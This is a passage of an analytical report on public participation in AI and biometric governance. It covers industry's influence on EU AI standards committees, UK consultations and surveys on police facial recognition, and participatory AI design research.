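| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that industry has a majority, counting consultancies as corporate because clients often pay them to attend. The European Commission replied in February 2026 with a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

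Neither count is fully reliable. The LinkedIn search missed many members, since the Commission spoke of more than 200 experts and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) of over 300. It may also have overrepresented consultants, who have more reason than others to advertise their membership. The survey's results are on a platform that outsiders can't access. The two counts may not conflict. If the 24 consultants in the first count were treated as independents, 62% of the 143 members would come from outside the corporations. The dispute would then be about whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to declare.

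The balance is no better in the national committees, which matter more because national delegations vote on draft standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society held two of the 89 places on the British committee and 4% of those on the French one. Of 52 listed members in the Netherlands, 30 came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but a head of delegation also helps to shape that position.

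### What a seat costs

A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands in agreement, then discovering that "they all have the same line manager". A small charity may struggle to pay for a single membership. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation called following the work and gathering members' comments a full-time job. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) lists the time commitment among the barriers that experts considered prohibitive for civil society.

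The EU pays four organisations to take part in setting standards on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. According to the Commission, they receive about €4.2 million a year between them for work on all standards, not just AI, and this covers most of their costs. They cannot vote, but the small business group runs the working group on risk management, and the trade union group leads the task group on inclusiveness.

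None of the four has the job of representing racial minorities, migrants, trans people or disabled people. Some other groups take part, including Equinet, the network of national bodies that deal with discrimination, but members of these communities mostly have to rely on somebody who represents them as consumers or workers.

International committees have even fewer such voices. A Huawei vice president chairs the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies, and company employees lead many of its working groups. More than a third of the European standards under development in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) argues that when poorer countries adopt European and international standards, they strengthen the hold of Western and Chinese companies and governments. Png adds that including more people from those countries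 may not help if others still set the agenda.

### The definition of risk

The committee can decide disputes over what counts as risk. An existing ISO standard for managing AI, edited by a Microsoft employee, treated risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company selling face recognition could weigh the harm of a wrongful match against its own lost profit.

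Large companies pushed to adopt the ISO standard in Europe, according to an expert on both committees. Others objected, and the members agreed to go through it line by line. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable. Community interests did better here than one would expect from the membership figures, because a small number of experts understood the difference and the Commission could refuse the result. The argument took more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies were delaying on purpose, but offered no proof. Whatever the cause, the committee's lateness helped to postpone the law.

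Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, accepts that standards tend to describe processes more than results. A company could therefore take every prescribed step to find bias in its data and still sell a system that wrongly matches Black women far more often than white men.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about industry's role in drafting the standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. The Commission defended that role, arguing that translating law into specifications takes people who know how the products work. It said the conflict-of-interest rules that the complainant wanted would have excluded everyone who makes those products. The Commission also said that anyone can comment on a finished draft, and that its own officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems.

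The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) largely accepts this defence. In the decision, dated 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and described the Commission's review of standards as meaningful. The Ombudsman also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, having noted in a letter that April complaints that the public could not see the committee's agendas, minutes or list of members.

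### Washington State and Washington, D.C.

In the United States, technology companies could take part in lawmaking more directly. Washington State passed a law on government use of facial recognition in March 2020. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was also a programme manager at Microsoft. This was legal and publicly known; the state's legislators are part-time, and many have other jobs. Microsoft supported the bill, and its president, Brad Smith, called the law a breakthrough. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium instead.

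The law has real safeguards. An agency must publish a report on a system and hold at least three community meetings before using it. Police generally need a warrant for live identification or continuous tracking. Vendors must let outsiders test their software for unequal error rates, though vendors choose the technical means. This suited Microsoft, which already sold its software as an online service that outsiders could easily test. The law is written on the assumption that agencies will use the technology, which Microsoft had good reason to prefer to a moratorium.

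Legislators had also planned a task force to study the subject, with seats for groups representing communities historically affected by surveillance. Governor Jay Inslee vetoed that section because the budget had no money for it, but he kept the rules that Microsoft had supported.

The White House tried a more open method in October 2021, when its science office asked the public for information about biometric technologies. It received 130 responses, from companies such as Clearview AI, campaigners such as the American Civil Liberties Union, and academics. One response, by Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues, described how biometrics fail disabled people. Anyone could respond, but people wrongly matched by a camera were unlikely to be reading official notices. A year later the office published a non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

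Federal politicians have since tried to limit what the states can do. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law overriding them. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the order cannot do so itself. It also told the drafters to exempt state governments' own use of AI, so Washington State's law should be safe from the proposal. State laws on how companies use biometrics would be more exposed, depending on how Congress defined AI.

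### Experts, officials and voters

Officials need researchers to explain what a rule would mean in practice, for example by defining "real time", designing a test or judging whether a difference in error rates is larger than chance. This gives researchers influence over the details, but elected and appointed officials decide whether to act on what they learn. Many researchers doubt that software can recognise emotions, as Henning notes. Parliament voted to ban police from using such software, but the governments disagreed, and the final law bans it only in workplaces and education. The Home Office likewise paid for tests of its face-matching software and then left the police to choose the setting.

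There are good reasons not to give researchers the last word, since ministers and members of parliament answer to both burglary victims and pedestrians. Giorgi criticises the standards process and objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights, but accepts that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complex.

Voters can hold governments to account only if they know what the governments asked for, and the ambassadors' minutes came out more than a year after the deal. Greece had specifically asked to be allowed to scan people at its border, but asylum seekers there could not have voted on the matter anyway. Molnar (2026), in *Why Global Majority Leadership Matters for Tech and Migration Policy Today*, writes that governments, international bodies and private firms usually lead discussions of border technology, with few or none of the people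 it affects. Visa restrictions kept some migrants from attending even a November 2025 meeting on the subject in Nairobi that was organised largely for people like them.

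## What do affected communities say when asked, and who listens?

Asylum seekers at the Greek border had no way to tell the EU what they thought of being scanned, but people in Britain have had several chances to give their opinion of police facial recognition. Pollsters have surveyed thousands of them, a research institute brought 50 together with experts, and ministers invited anyone to write in. Most people approve of the technology in some form. Approval is weaker among Black people, gay people and anyone who distrusts the police, and how strong it appears depends heavily on the wording of the question.

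### Two in three in favour

British ministers rely mainly on the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). In January 2025 researchers invited 9,676 randomly chosen members of a standing panel in England and Wales to answer questions online, and 3,920 people aged 16 or over did so. Overall, 64% supported police use of facial recognition, though only 14% did so strongly, and 11% opposed it.

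White, heterosexual and older respondents were significantly more likely to support the technology. Black respondents, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, men, graduates and people under 35 were significantly more likely to oppose it. Support was 81% among those who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all, though only 39% of the latter group were opposed.

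The researchers invited extra people from ethnic minorities, which makes this a better source on minority opinion than most polls. The sample still included only 207 Black people, 497 Asian people and 233 people who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or similar. A percentage based on 207 people can easily be eight points out in either direction. That is precise enough to detect a large difference between Black and white opinion, but not to compare Black women with Black men, or Black residents of Croydon with those of Cardiff. About 23 respondents described their gender as something other than male or female. The headline findings have no breakdown for disabled people or migrants.

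Polls with other sponsors found much the same overall level of support. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* is based on a June 2025 survey of more than 2,000 adults, carried out in partnership with Liberty, a civil liberties group that has fought police facial recognition in court. POST, Parliament's research service, describes the results as similar to the Home Office's. The survey also found that many people did not know how little regulation there was, so some of the support may come from people who believe the law already sets firm limits.

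In the Home Office's figures, Black respondents, gay and bisexual respondents, men and graduates were more likely than others to have heard a good deal about police facial recognition, and also more likely to oppose it. People over 55 had also heard more about it, but were more likely to support it. These findings do not support the assumption, common among the industry and police speakers whom Lawless observed, that people who understood the technology would accept it.

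### The same people, asked differently

The Home Office's researchers also described four uses of the technology and asked how acceptable each was. In the last, which the police call operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone in the street with a phone and searches a police database for the face.

| Use by police | Always acceptable | Always or usually | At least sometimes | Never |
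|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a database for a suspect's face after a crime | 36% | 81% | 97% | 1% |
| Live cameras looking for vulnerable people | 31% | 65% | 91% | 5% |
| Live cameras looking for suspects | 24% | 59% | 88% | 8% |
| Photographing a person an officer has approached | 17% | 50% | 84% | 11% |

While 88% of the public accept live cameras looking for suspects, only 24% accept them without conditions. A minister and a campaigner could each truthfully quote the figure that supports their case.

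Acceptance also varied by place, with 79% finding live cameras always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, 36% in low-crime areas and 37% on residential streets. Many of those who approved of cameras in high-crime areas presumably live elsewhere, so they were agreeing to surveillance of other people's neighbourhoods. When asked about their own behaviour, 21% said they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area with live cameras, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say this.

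The Home Office emphasises the answers of 306 people who said that live cameras used to look for suspects were never acceptable. When shown a list of offences, 54% of them accepted the cameras for murder, and only 30% still refused them for everything. Some of these people had probably not thought about murder when they first answered. But some may have ticked it because they worried about seeming indifferent to murder.

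Wording particularly affected answers about bias. When the Home Office showed people a list of possible concerns, 20% ticked bias, compared with 68% for hacking or misuse and 49% for false identification. In a survey for the ICO, 49% agreed that facial recognition may work less well for some groups. The surveys had different samples, but picking a worry from a long list is also a stricter test of concern than agreeing with a statement.

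The Home Office's respondents also lacked some relevant information. Police chiefs had known of the bias in the police database software since September 2024, but the Home Office published the independent findings on the same day as the survey results, almost eleven months after people had answered. The Home Office and its contractor wrote the questions after consulting the police chiefs' council, the College of Policing and an ethics committee that advises the Home Office. They do not list any group representing people whom the software tends to misidentify among those consulted.

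*'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners had concerns about the cameras, including errors, racial bias and privacy. This is compatible with the Home Office's result, because about nine in ten of the Home Office's respondents ticked at least one concern and most of those who did still supported police use.

Photographing people in the street was the least popular use in the survey, and respondents from ethnic minorities were more likely than others to call it unacceptable in all cases. They may have had good reason. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), a blog summary of a Guardian report, gives the force's figures for 2025, when officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under 10. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, but only about 7% of the local population and 11% of arrests. Even relative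 to arrests, officers scanned them at about two and a half times the rate for white people. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach. In November 2026, the Metropolitan Police announced a trial of handheld scans by 100 officers. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) objected because officers would not need the person's consent.

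### Fifty people and sixty hours

Surveys leave little room for people's reasons or for what they would think after hearing the evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, tried a slower method. Peppin (2021), in *The Citizens' Biometrics Council*, describes how a recruitment agency chose members of the public from around Bristol and Manchester, aiming for a mix of ages, ethnicities, incomes, disabilities and attitudes to data. The institute wanted 60 members and ended with 50, and it paid everyone who took part. Between February and October 2020, with a long break for the pandemic, the members spent 60 hours in workshops. They questioned police strategists, technology developers, regulators and campaigners, then wrote recommendations on what is and isn't acceptable.

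The Bristol and Manchester groups worked separately and raised much the same themes, so one persuasive member is less likely to have driven the results. However, both groups had the same organisers and evidence.

The people with most at stake can still go unheard in a mixed group, so the institute held separate "Community Voices" workshops for people from minority ethnic groups, LGBTQI people and disabled people, recruited through charities and community groups. Each workshop had seven to twelve members. Before the Council started, each group met for about two hours to advise on what the Council should discuss, and it met again afterwards to comment on the findings. At least one person from each workshop also sat on the Council.

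The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making visible the invisible* (2020) describes the first round of these meetings. In Bristol, people talked mainly about the police. Speaking about families with young Black sons, one parent said that past dealings with officers led people to reject anything new the police introduced. Another participant said "for me the terror comes from the police". In Brighton, a trans participant said of airport scanners, "My body will tell you I'm trans whether I want to or not." In Manchester, someone pointed out that voice assistants often fail people with speech impairments, and asked whether services that depend on them would shut those people out.

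Participants also complained that nobody had asked them. One compared biometrics with tasers, which the Home Office had simply introduced. In the institute's earlier national survey, 56% of people from Black and minority ethnic backgrounds thought the public should be able to consent to facial recognition or opt out of it, compared with 46% of all respondents. More accurate software would not resolve these objections, which concern who uses the technology and whether people can refuse it.

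The Community Voices groups had about four hours each to advise the Council, which wrote the recommendations. Their influence is visible mainly in the Council's themes, where bias, discrimination and inequality were prominent. The Council recommended fuller legislation, an independent body with authority to oversee biometrics, and minimum standards for designing and using them. These are conditions for using biometrics, and a police force could accept them. This counts against any suspicion that the institute, which had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, steered the members.

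Since the institute had set up the Council on its own initiative, no minister had to reply. In November 2026, more than five years later, the government promised a law and an independent watchdog, much as the Council had advised. The Council may have helped, but its influence can't be separated from other pressure for reform. The Court of Appeal had found "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework in August 2020, and the Information Commissioner's Office and two former commissioners had also said that the law was out of date.

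### A consultation with the rollout under way

The Home Office ran its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In the consultation document, ministers promised to respond within 12 weeks, but they took almost 38.

Ministers had already decided that the police should use facial recognition and were asking how. The Home Office's *Options assessment* states that the consultation will lead to "a series of legislative measures to enable" its use, and that the government wants regulation to encourage fast and wide adoption of AI. An elected government is entitled to settle the policy and consult on the details, but people who wanted the cameras gone had no obvious place to say so. This is the kind of narrowed agenda Bachrach and Baratz described.

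Police and ministers went ahead with live facial recognition without waiting for the results of the Home Office consultation. According to Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), ten forces already owned and regularly used the technology. In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the home secretary announced a rollout across England and Wales. Big Brother Watch called the timing "especially egregious". The British Transport Police announced their own plans soon after the consultation closed. Zoë Garbett, the London Assembly member who had called for a pause, told Computer Weekly that this "makes a mockery of the process".

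The Home Office's consultation received 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails, which the ministry did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). That was sensible, since people who answer consultations usually have strong views. The ministry considered the responses alongside its survey and its meetings with police, regulators, academics and campaigners. It also held a public dialogue with under-represented groups and published the findings separately. The Home Office's *Equalities impact assessment* (2025) had promised this work in order to reach people who would not normally answer a consultation.

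The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) is the government's formal response. In its introduction, ministers list the dialogue among their evidence and conclude that the public supports a specific law, while acknowledging differing views on what it should contain. They do not link any particular measure in the introduction to what under-represented groups said.

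An official had signed the equality assessment ten days before the consultation opened. It acknowledged possible indirect discrimination by race, sex and age because of the police database software, and by religion or age if officers treated people with covered faces differently. It identified none for disabled or trans people. That conclusion is partly defensible for trans people, because police matching software does not need to assign a gender, but it is weaker for disabled people. Researchers had found that false matches were more likely for people with Down syndrome. The National Physical Laboratory's later test of live cameras did not cover disability, and officials are unlikely to find discrimination against disabled people without testing for it. The Home Office said it would review the assessment during 2026.

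### What campaigners asked for

JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the rules to cover every public body that enforces the law, including councils, the tax authority and the benefits department. Page wanted the same standards for police and private users such as shops (*Two cameras, two rules*). Liberty asked for limits like those in EU law and for independent authorisation of each use. Statewatch, in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, warned against copying the EU, whose safeguards it considered vague and easy to get round, and asked the government to halt the rollout. Gikay (2026) opposed both bans and moratoria, and favoured levels of authorisation that vary with the use.

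In May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included a framework for facial recognition in a Police Reform Bill. Campaigners then had to decide whether to negotiate its terms. In June, twelve organisations sent the Home Office what they called the "minimum, necessary protections", according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). They explained in Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026) that many of them thought the technology an unacceptable risk in many contexts, but had settled for pragmatic limits comparable with Europe's. They gave up part of their position before negotiations began, much as members of the European Parliament did after voting for a full ban.

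The government published its response on 4 November 2026.

| Request | Who made it | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| A specific law | Citizens' Biometrics Council and many others | Accepted, through the Police Reform Bill |
| An independent watchdog | Citizens' Biometrics Council and many others | Accepted; it could seek an injunction against a force in extreme cases |
| Coverage of other public bodies | JUSTICE | Accepted |
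| The same rules for private users | Page | A separate legal code for businesses |
| Limits comparable with EU law | Twelve organisations, Liberty | Not settled; use must be "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| A halt to the rollout | Statewatch | Refused; the number of vans is to triple |

The people who took part in these exercises got much of what they wanted on oversight, but nothing that would reduce the number of cameras. The government is proposing a new law and a new regulator, so it would be unfair to call the whole process participation-washing. The term better fits the decision to expand, which ministers had announced before they could have read the replies.

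Some of the concessions may be small. Police forces will be able to use live cameras only when officers believe wanted people could be present. London has about nine million residents and the Metropolitan Police's watchlists have held nearly 17,000 names, so officers could believe this of almost any busy street. The government also promised independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, but did not mention disability.

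William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he listed seven unanswered questions, including how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular technology was acceptable, and whether the new watchdog would have enough money. Ministers had not yet laid the bill before Parliament. Until it passes, police forces remain under the existing mix of common law, statutes and guidance.

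According to the equality assessment, the consultation focused on law enforcement, and immigration use was possible in future. *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Home Office had published a policy for live facial recognition in administrative immigration enforcement. The government had not yet published its response to the consultation. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group for EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in immigration records could cause officers to stop people who have every right to be there.

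### What 173 arrests can show

The government argues for expansion on the grounds that the cameras catch dangerous people. The Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, almost one a day. The Home Office also reports that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21% there compared with the previous year, twice the fall in crime overall. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the conditions placed on them, which matters more to the women these men might have harmed than any argument about who sat on a committee.

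However, arrests do not always lead to convictions, and the Home Office acknowledges in its equality assessment that there is little data linking facial recognition arrests to court outcomes. It has begun a formal evaluation. Some of the 173 people would have been caught anyway, for example at a traffic stop or when police visited their home, so the cameras' benefit is limited to the additional arrests and any time saved on the others.

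The fall in crime is harder still to interpret without a comparison area. Crime might have fallen just as much in similar town centres without cameras, or it might have moved a few streets away. Police often choose to put cameras where crime is unusually high, and crime tends to drop back after a bad year whatever they do. Much violence against women also happens at home, where street cameras can't see it, so the cameras alone are unlikely to have caused the larger fall. They may have contributed by helping to remove a few prolific offenders, but nobody can tell from the totals.

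These figures also leave out the drawbacks. To judge whether the arrests justify using the cameras, residents would need to know how many faces the cameras scanned, how many people officers stopped by mistake, and the ethnicity of both groups. The Metropolitan Police publishes counts of this kind for its deployments, and the government could have included them with the arrest figures.

### Scotland and Western Australia

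Scotland consulted the public before its police had live facial recognition cameras. The Scottish Police Authority's *National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition* (2025) included a national survey, five focus groups with representative organisations and a call for written submissions, most of which opposed the technology. Police Scotland confirmed in August 2025 that it would adopt it, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish police invite public feedback on law enforcement use of biometric tech*. Consulting early gave opponents time to prepare their arguments but did not prevent adoption.

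The WA Police Force did much of its assessment internally. Its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) is dated 10 May, the month before its marked van began scanning faces. The force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page states that deployments are open and time-limited, and that those near hospitals, schools and places of worship must pass extra scrutiny. Its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Trial* announcement describes the aim as "protecting people, not watching people".

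The WA Police Force answered no to a question in its privacy assessment about whether the activity will "primarily or especially affect Aboriginal people". That answer is defensible for "primarily", because the van scans everyone who passes, but harder to defend for "especially". The alert list comes from police records, and Aboriginal people make up a far larger share of the state's prisoners than of its population. If the list is similarly skewed, officers will approach Aboriginal people more often than others, even if the software never makes a mistake. Aboriginal people were the obvious people to consult, but Burt reported that the advocates who complained in August thought the consultation was too rushed to be adequate.

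The state's information commissioner had a different objection. OIC WA (2026) welcomed the police's work on privacy, but pointed out that scanning a face in public collects sensitive information even if the system keeps it only briefly. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* quotes the commissioner's warning of "collective privacy harms", which fall on a whole community as well as on individuals. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, asked whether the police had started in June to get ahead of the state's new privacy principles, which took effect on 1 July. Its only evidence was the dates, and the police may simply have been ready to start.

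### Who speaks for a community?

These exercises produced different answers partly because different people took part. Polls come closest to counting everyone, and they protect against treating the loudest voices as typical. But they give equal weight to the many respondents who face little risk from the cameras. About three quarters of the people in the Home Office's survey were white, and white people have far lower false match rates in the police database, so a majority can approve of a risk that falls mostly on others. Respondents also cannot propose anything or make their support depend on a safeguard that the researchers left out.

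Organisers often know people whom the police have stopped, and they have time to read a technical report. In August 2026 eight groups, including Race Equality First and the policing campaign Stopwatch, asked Nottinghamshire Police to stop introducing live facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). That autumn a coalition working on digital, racial and migrant justice held public meetings in London, Manchester and Bristol, advertised in Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance*. Kids of Colour and the Northern Police Monitoring Project spoke at the Manchester meeting. But no one elected these groups, and people who come to a meeting called "Safety Not Surveillance" have probably made up their minds. Campaigners also disagree with one another, as Statewatch and the twelve organisations did over whether to follow EU law.

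The survey supports campaigners who say that police facial recognition worries Black communities in particular, since Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose it. It does not show that most Black people want it banned. Some live in the places where crime is worst and want the police to have the cameras. Gikay's preference for graded rules over bans would suit them better than the halt Statewatch wants.

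Elected politicians have the best claim to decide, because voters can remove them, but they disagree with each other. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, represents part of Croydon, where the fixed cameras were. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports her saying in November that the public "by and large" supports the technology and that it should not be used to chase parking fines. Garbett, who also represents Londoners, wants the technology paused. Jones can put her view into a bill, while Garbett can only ask questions and publish reports.

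Some of the people with the most at stake are missing from all three groups. The two children under 10 whom South Wales officers scanned were too young for the Home Office's survey and too young to vote. Many of the migrants whom immigration officers will look for can't vote in a general election either, and someone whose papers are not in order takes a risk by speaking at a public meeting. They depend on others to raise the subject for them, as Narita did, and the government doesn't have to act on the views it receives.

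## Does taking part in design give communities a real say?

In a consultation, people comment on a system that somebody else has planned. Participatory design promises more, because the people who will use or live with a technology help to make it. The method developed among trade unions that could bargain over new machines. Many AI projects have since borrowed it, usually without giving participants comparable bargaining power.

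### Unions, peasants and planners

In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers worked with the unions so that workers could influence how employers introduced automation. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard helped the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to study production-planning systems before negotiating over them. By 1975, a national agreement gave Norwegian workers the right to be informed about new computer systems and to elect their own specialist representatives. The unions were strong enough to make employers listen, so workers did not have to rely on the designers' sympathy.

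Large American companies took up the method for a different purpose. *Power to the People* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that makers of office technology involved users to improve their products and save time and money. Customers got better products, but the people who took part did not necessarily gain anything.

Latin American researchers developed a similar idea. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire taught adults to read by discussing their living conditions with them. In Colombia in the early 1970s, the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda did research alongside peasant organisations campaigning for land. Their work helped shape participatory action research. Data & Society (2023), a US research institute, describes this as research in which the affected community takes the lead in identifying problems and builds its own power to make decisions.

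Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban districts. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", because it lets officials claim to have considered every side. Arnstein wrote that this had happened in most of about 1,000 local anti-poverty programmes and expected it to happen again in most Model Cities programmes.

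### Eight rungs at a bus station

The table applies the eight rungs of Arnstein's ladder to an invented case in which police want to put live facial recognition in a bus station.

| Rung | Arnstein's group | What residents get |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A residents' organisation manages security at the station and decides whether to have cameras |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats on the board that approves or rejects the cameras |
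| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and police negotiate the watchlist rules and the threshold, and neither side can change them alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two residents join a panel that advises the police chief, who decides |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A survey and a public meeting, with no promise that the answers will count |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Posters and a web page, after the police have signed the contract |
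| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Sessions meant to cure residents of their mistrust |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Seats on a committee whose membership list the police present as proof of support |

On Arnstein's ladder of participation, real power begins at partnership. Below that, people may advise, but powerholders keep the right to decide. The Home Office's survey and consultation on facial recognition belong on the fourth rung, consultation, because Arnstein listed attitude surveys and public hearings among its usual methods. Arnstein accepted that consultation can be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but called it a sham if it isn't combined with other forms of participation.

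Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification. It ranks people's power over a decision regardless of how much the decision matters. Residents with a majority on a board that chooses the wording of the warning signs would be on the seventh rung, but they could not block the cameras. The ladder also does not distinguish between residents. A neighbourhood association that controlled the station might install cameras to keep out teenagers from other districts.

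Arnstein listed objections to citizen control, including its cost and the break-up of public services, but still argued for it. Birhane and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that matters such as the coercive enforcement of law need the authority of democratic institutions, which participation exercises run by companies or parallel bodies cannot replace. If they are right, citizen control is the wrong aim for a police camera, but residents could still negotiate its use, or veto it, under rules made by elected politicians.

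### What eighty projects let people decide

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examines how much power AI projects give participants in practice. It draws on nine traditions, including participatory design and participatory action research, and reduces them to four questions: why a project involves people, what they may influence, who takes part, and how. It also describes four modes of participation, in which designers consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing existing options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process.

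A search of computing conferences found 80 papers about AI systems designed with participatory methods. Two researchers classified each paper and settled disagreements by discussion.

| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, its features, its objective or its threshold | 8 |
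| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Discuss at an early stage how participation should work | 0 |
| Rule out AI | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. If a police face recognition app followed this pattern, the developers would pick the residents, who would comment, probably once, on what officers see on screen. The residents would have at most a one in ten chance of influencing the match threshold.

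The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Delgado and colleagues note, the sample included only AI projects. If residents had persuaded a team not to build its system, the team would have had no design to write about, and the project would probably not have been in the sample. Refusals may therefore be more common than the published research suggests. The sample also leaves out most work outside computing conferences, and biometrics is only a small part of the field it covers.

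Interviews with 12 of the papers' authors help explain the pattern. Company researchers had to fit participation to targets set by management. Academics needed quick publications, and their projects often lasted a single semester. One interviewee regretted having started with "the people we could easily contact", which left out some of those the project was meant to benefit. Another, who worked on social welfare, pointed out that children had no say because the law did not let them make decisions.

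Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and reached much the same result, that most of the work informed or consulted people. They also found that papers often describe participation in ways that make it hard to tell how much power anyone had. Delgado and colleagues had to rely on such descriptions too, so their counts may miss influence that a paper didn't mention, or include influence that people hardly had in practice.

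### A newer count

A more recent collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), seems to contradict these findings. It covers 131 participatory AI projects that began between 2006 and 2026. Communities led 39 of them, and only six were public consultations. Participants influenced how to define the problem in 85 projects and how to govern the system in 72.

The two studies chose their projects differently. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for affected people to influence decisions, and excluded user testing that lacked one. Many of the projects that Delgado and colleagues counted would probably not have qualified. Mushkani also concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work, and warns that the collection is not a census. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe.

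The studies agree that participation in building the model itself is limited. Mushkani's 131 projects were selected for sharing influence with participants, yet participants had a role in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in nine. Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that communities could take part in training the largest AI models, which can cost more than a billion dollars. They focus instead on systems that developers adapt from those models for a particular use.

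Police forces are in a similar position, because they buy finished face recognition software from firms such as NEC and Idemia. Residents who work with their local force cannot change the photographs the software was trained on. But they could influence the match threshold, the watchlist and where officers use the software, which often matter more to the people scanned.

It is hard to say how long participation lasts. Delgado and colleagues found 68 projects in which designers asked people for their preferences or values, and in 57 of them the designers asked only once. Mushkani's collection gives an end year for just 29 of its 131 projects. It marks 79 as active, but many of these are new, and a web page can still list a project as active after its funding has run out.

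A two-year project in Montréal gives some idea of what sustained involvement can achieve. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes the project's work with 30 community organisations on AI-generated pictures of public spaces. The organisations suggested 634 ideas about what makes a place inclusive, which the project condensed into six criteria. People then compared pairs of images against these criteria, and the project used their choices to adjust an image generator.

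When residents judged the results, 700 of their 2,100 judgments favoured the adjusted image generator, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Participation did change the software, but in over half the comparisons it made no difference that residents cared about. Mushkani argues that developers should treat the neutral answers as a reason for further discussion, not as noise. The participants also had far more influence over the pictures than over Montréal's streets, which the city still plans.

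### Who gains from taking part

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn the field against "participation-washing", or claiming legitimacy from public involvement that had no power to change the outcome. They distinguish between participation as work, participation as consultation and participation as justice, and define the last as a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.

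Much of the work people contribute to biometric systems is unpaid, and they may not know they are doing it. Facebook's users, for example, helped to build DeepFace when the company trained it on photographs they had uploaded. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, pay people and let them withdraw. Sony did all of this for FHIBE, its collection of photographs used with consent, but the participants still had no say in what the company would test.

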